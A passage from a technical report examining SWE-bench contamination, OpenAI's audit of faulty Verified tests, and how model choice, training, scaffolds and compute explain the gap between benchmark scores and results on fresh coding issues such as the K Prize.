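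Weaker models depended more on contaminated issues. The best Qwen2.5-Coder submission fell from 32.8% to 25.0%, a relative drop of 24%, and the best GPT-4 submission had a relative drop of 42.5%.

### Why OpenAI dropped Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published the strongest evidence that leading models have memorized SWE-bench answers. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the test.

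The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and it found faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. For example, one set of tests for the Python tool Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a system that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

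Faulty tests lower scores, so they can't explain why Verified scores were so high, but they do suggest an innocent reason for low scores on new issues. If Verified still had this many faults after people had screened it so heavily, a set collected in three months could easily have had more.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added the setting around version 4.1, which apparently came from the release notes. BenchChecker would miss this kind of leak because it looks only for code.

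OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix for one Django issue from only the problem's ID number.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. As a rough guide, if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 problems because of contamination, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. That figure leaves out any help contamination may have given on problems with fair tests.

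By September 2026 the evidence at the top of the leaderboard was stronger. Vals AI, an AI testing company, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's auditors had found serious faults in about 82 of the problems, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least about 67 of those. Either its fixes included details that the issues left out, whether learned in training or guessed, or many of the faulty tests were easier to pass than the auditors believed. In either case, a score this high does little to explain how the systems of July 2025 got to 75%.

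### What the model and the computing power add

Differences between models were large enough to account for most of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resolved 26.7% of a set of issues from March and April 2025, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in the same scaffold, resolved 3.2% of the same issues. GPT-4.1's rate was about eight times as high, on issues that were all new to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and almost all new to GPT-4.1.

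The September 2025 results in SWE-rebench (2026) suggest roughly what a leading closed model might have scored in a contest like the K Prize. GPT-5, released a month earlier, resolved 41.2% of the issues at medium reasoning effort. It had resolved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands. The scaffolds were different, so the comparison is loose, but 41.2% is more than five times the winning K Prize score.

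Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 3.2% is a poor guide to what a K Prize entrant could achieve with the model. Badertdinov and colleagues found that it often failed because it made up the computer's replies or repeated formatting errors until its run ended. Training can correct these errors. Five systems that other teams built on the same model scored between 32.0% and 51.0% on Verified, where the model had scored 4.9% in the simple scaffold. Training and a better scaffold made up to a tenfold difference on the same problems, as large as the gap between the K Prize's winning score and the Verified record.

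*SWE-Swiss* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured these gains after each stage of training. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, which resolved 11.8% of Verified when it wrote one patch per issue. They trained it on 10,254 examples of finding the right files, repairing code and writing tests, and the score rose to 36.0%. They then had it write patches for the full set of about 12,000 issues that the repair examples came from, rewarding patches that passed the tests and penalizing those that failed, and the score rose to 45.0%.

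The last gain came from repeated sampling, which raised SWE-Swiss-32B's score to 60.2%. The system wrote 120 candidate patches for each issue, checked them against existing tests and tests it had generated, and favored the patch that appeared most often or most resembled the others.

No K Prize entrant could have copied this recipe, because its training examples came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025, after entries had closed. Writing 120 patches in five minutes would also mean finishing one every two and a half seconds, even with no time set aside for testing. But the 45.0% score needed only one patch per issue. If it lost between 18% and 55% of its value on new issues, as scores did in the earlier comparisons, it would still be between 20% and 37%.

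This suggests that the model's size did not limit the winner to 7.5%. The training methods available by March 2025, the time limit and the probable penalty for wrong patches all seem to have mattered, but no experiment has separated their effects.

Larger models also gain from more generous settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.2% on Verified when Zhang and colleagues stopped it after 60 steps. Other reported scores were 60.6% in OpenHands and 70.3% in Anthropic's own scaffold. The SWE-bench website now shows results from one standard scaffold by default to make models easier to compare.

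### Scores on new issues in 2026

For its February 2026 results, SWE-rebench tested models on 57 issues from 46 projects. The three models below the top two in this selection are open-weight and small enough to run on the contest's hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the largest needs 62 of the 96 gigabytes that four L4 processors provide, although long runs need extra memory.

| Model | Resolve rate |
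|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 38.9% |

The scores for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B may be partly contaminated, because SWE-rebench added both models in April 2026 and some of the issues may be older than the models. Devstral Small 2 is a safer example, since its version number dates it to December 2025. Its score of 38.9% is based on only 57 issues, but the 95% interval, about 27% to 52%, is still far above the K Prize winner's range.

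Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from easier conditions. SWE-rebench removed its 80-step limit and began giving models the names of the functions its tests call, so that a correct patch would no longer fail for using a different name. Devstral Small 2 also processed about 2.1 million tokens, or word fragments, per issue. The testing software could reuse earlier work for 97% of them, which left about 56,000 to process from scratch. Doing that in a five-minute run would require nearly 190 tokens a second, and more if the run also had to include the project's tests. Nobody has published a test of these newer models on four L4 processors under the K Prize's time limit.
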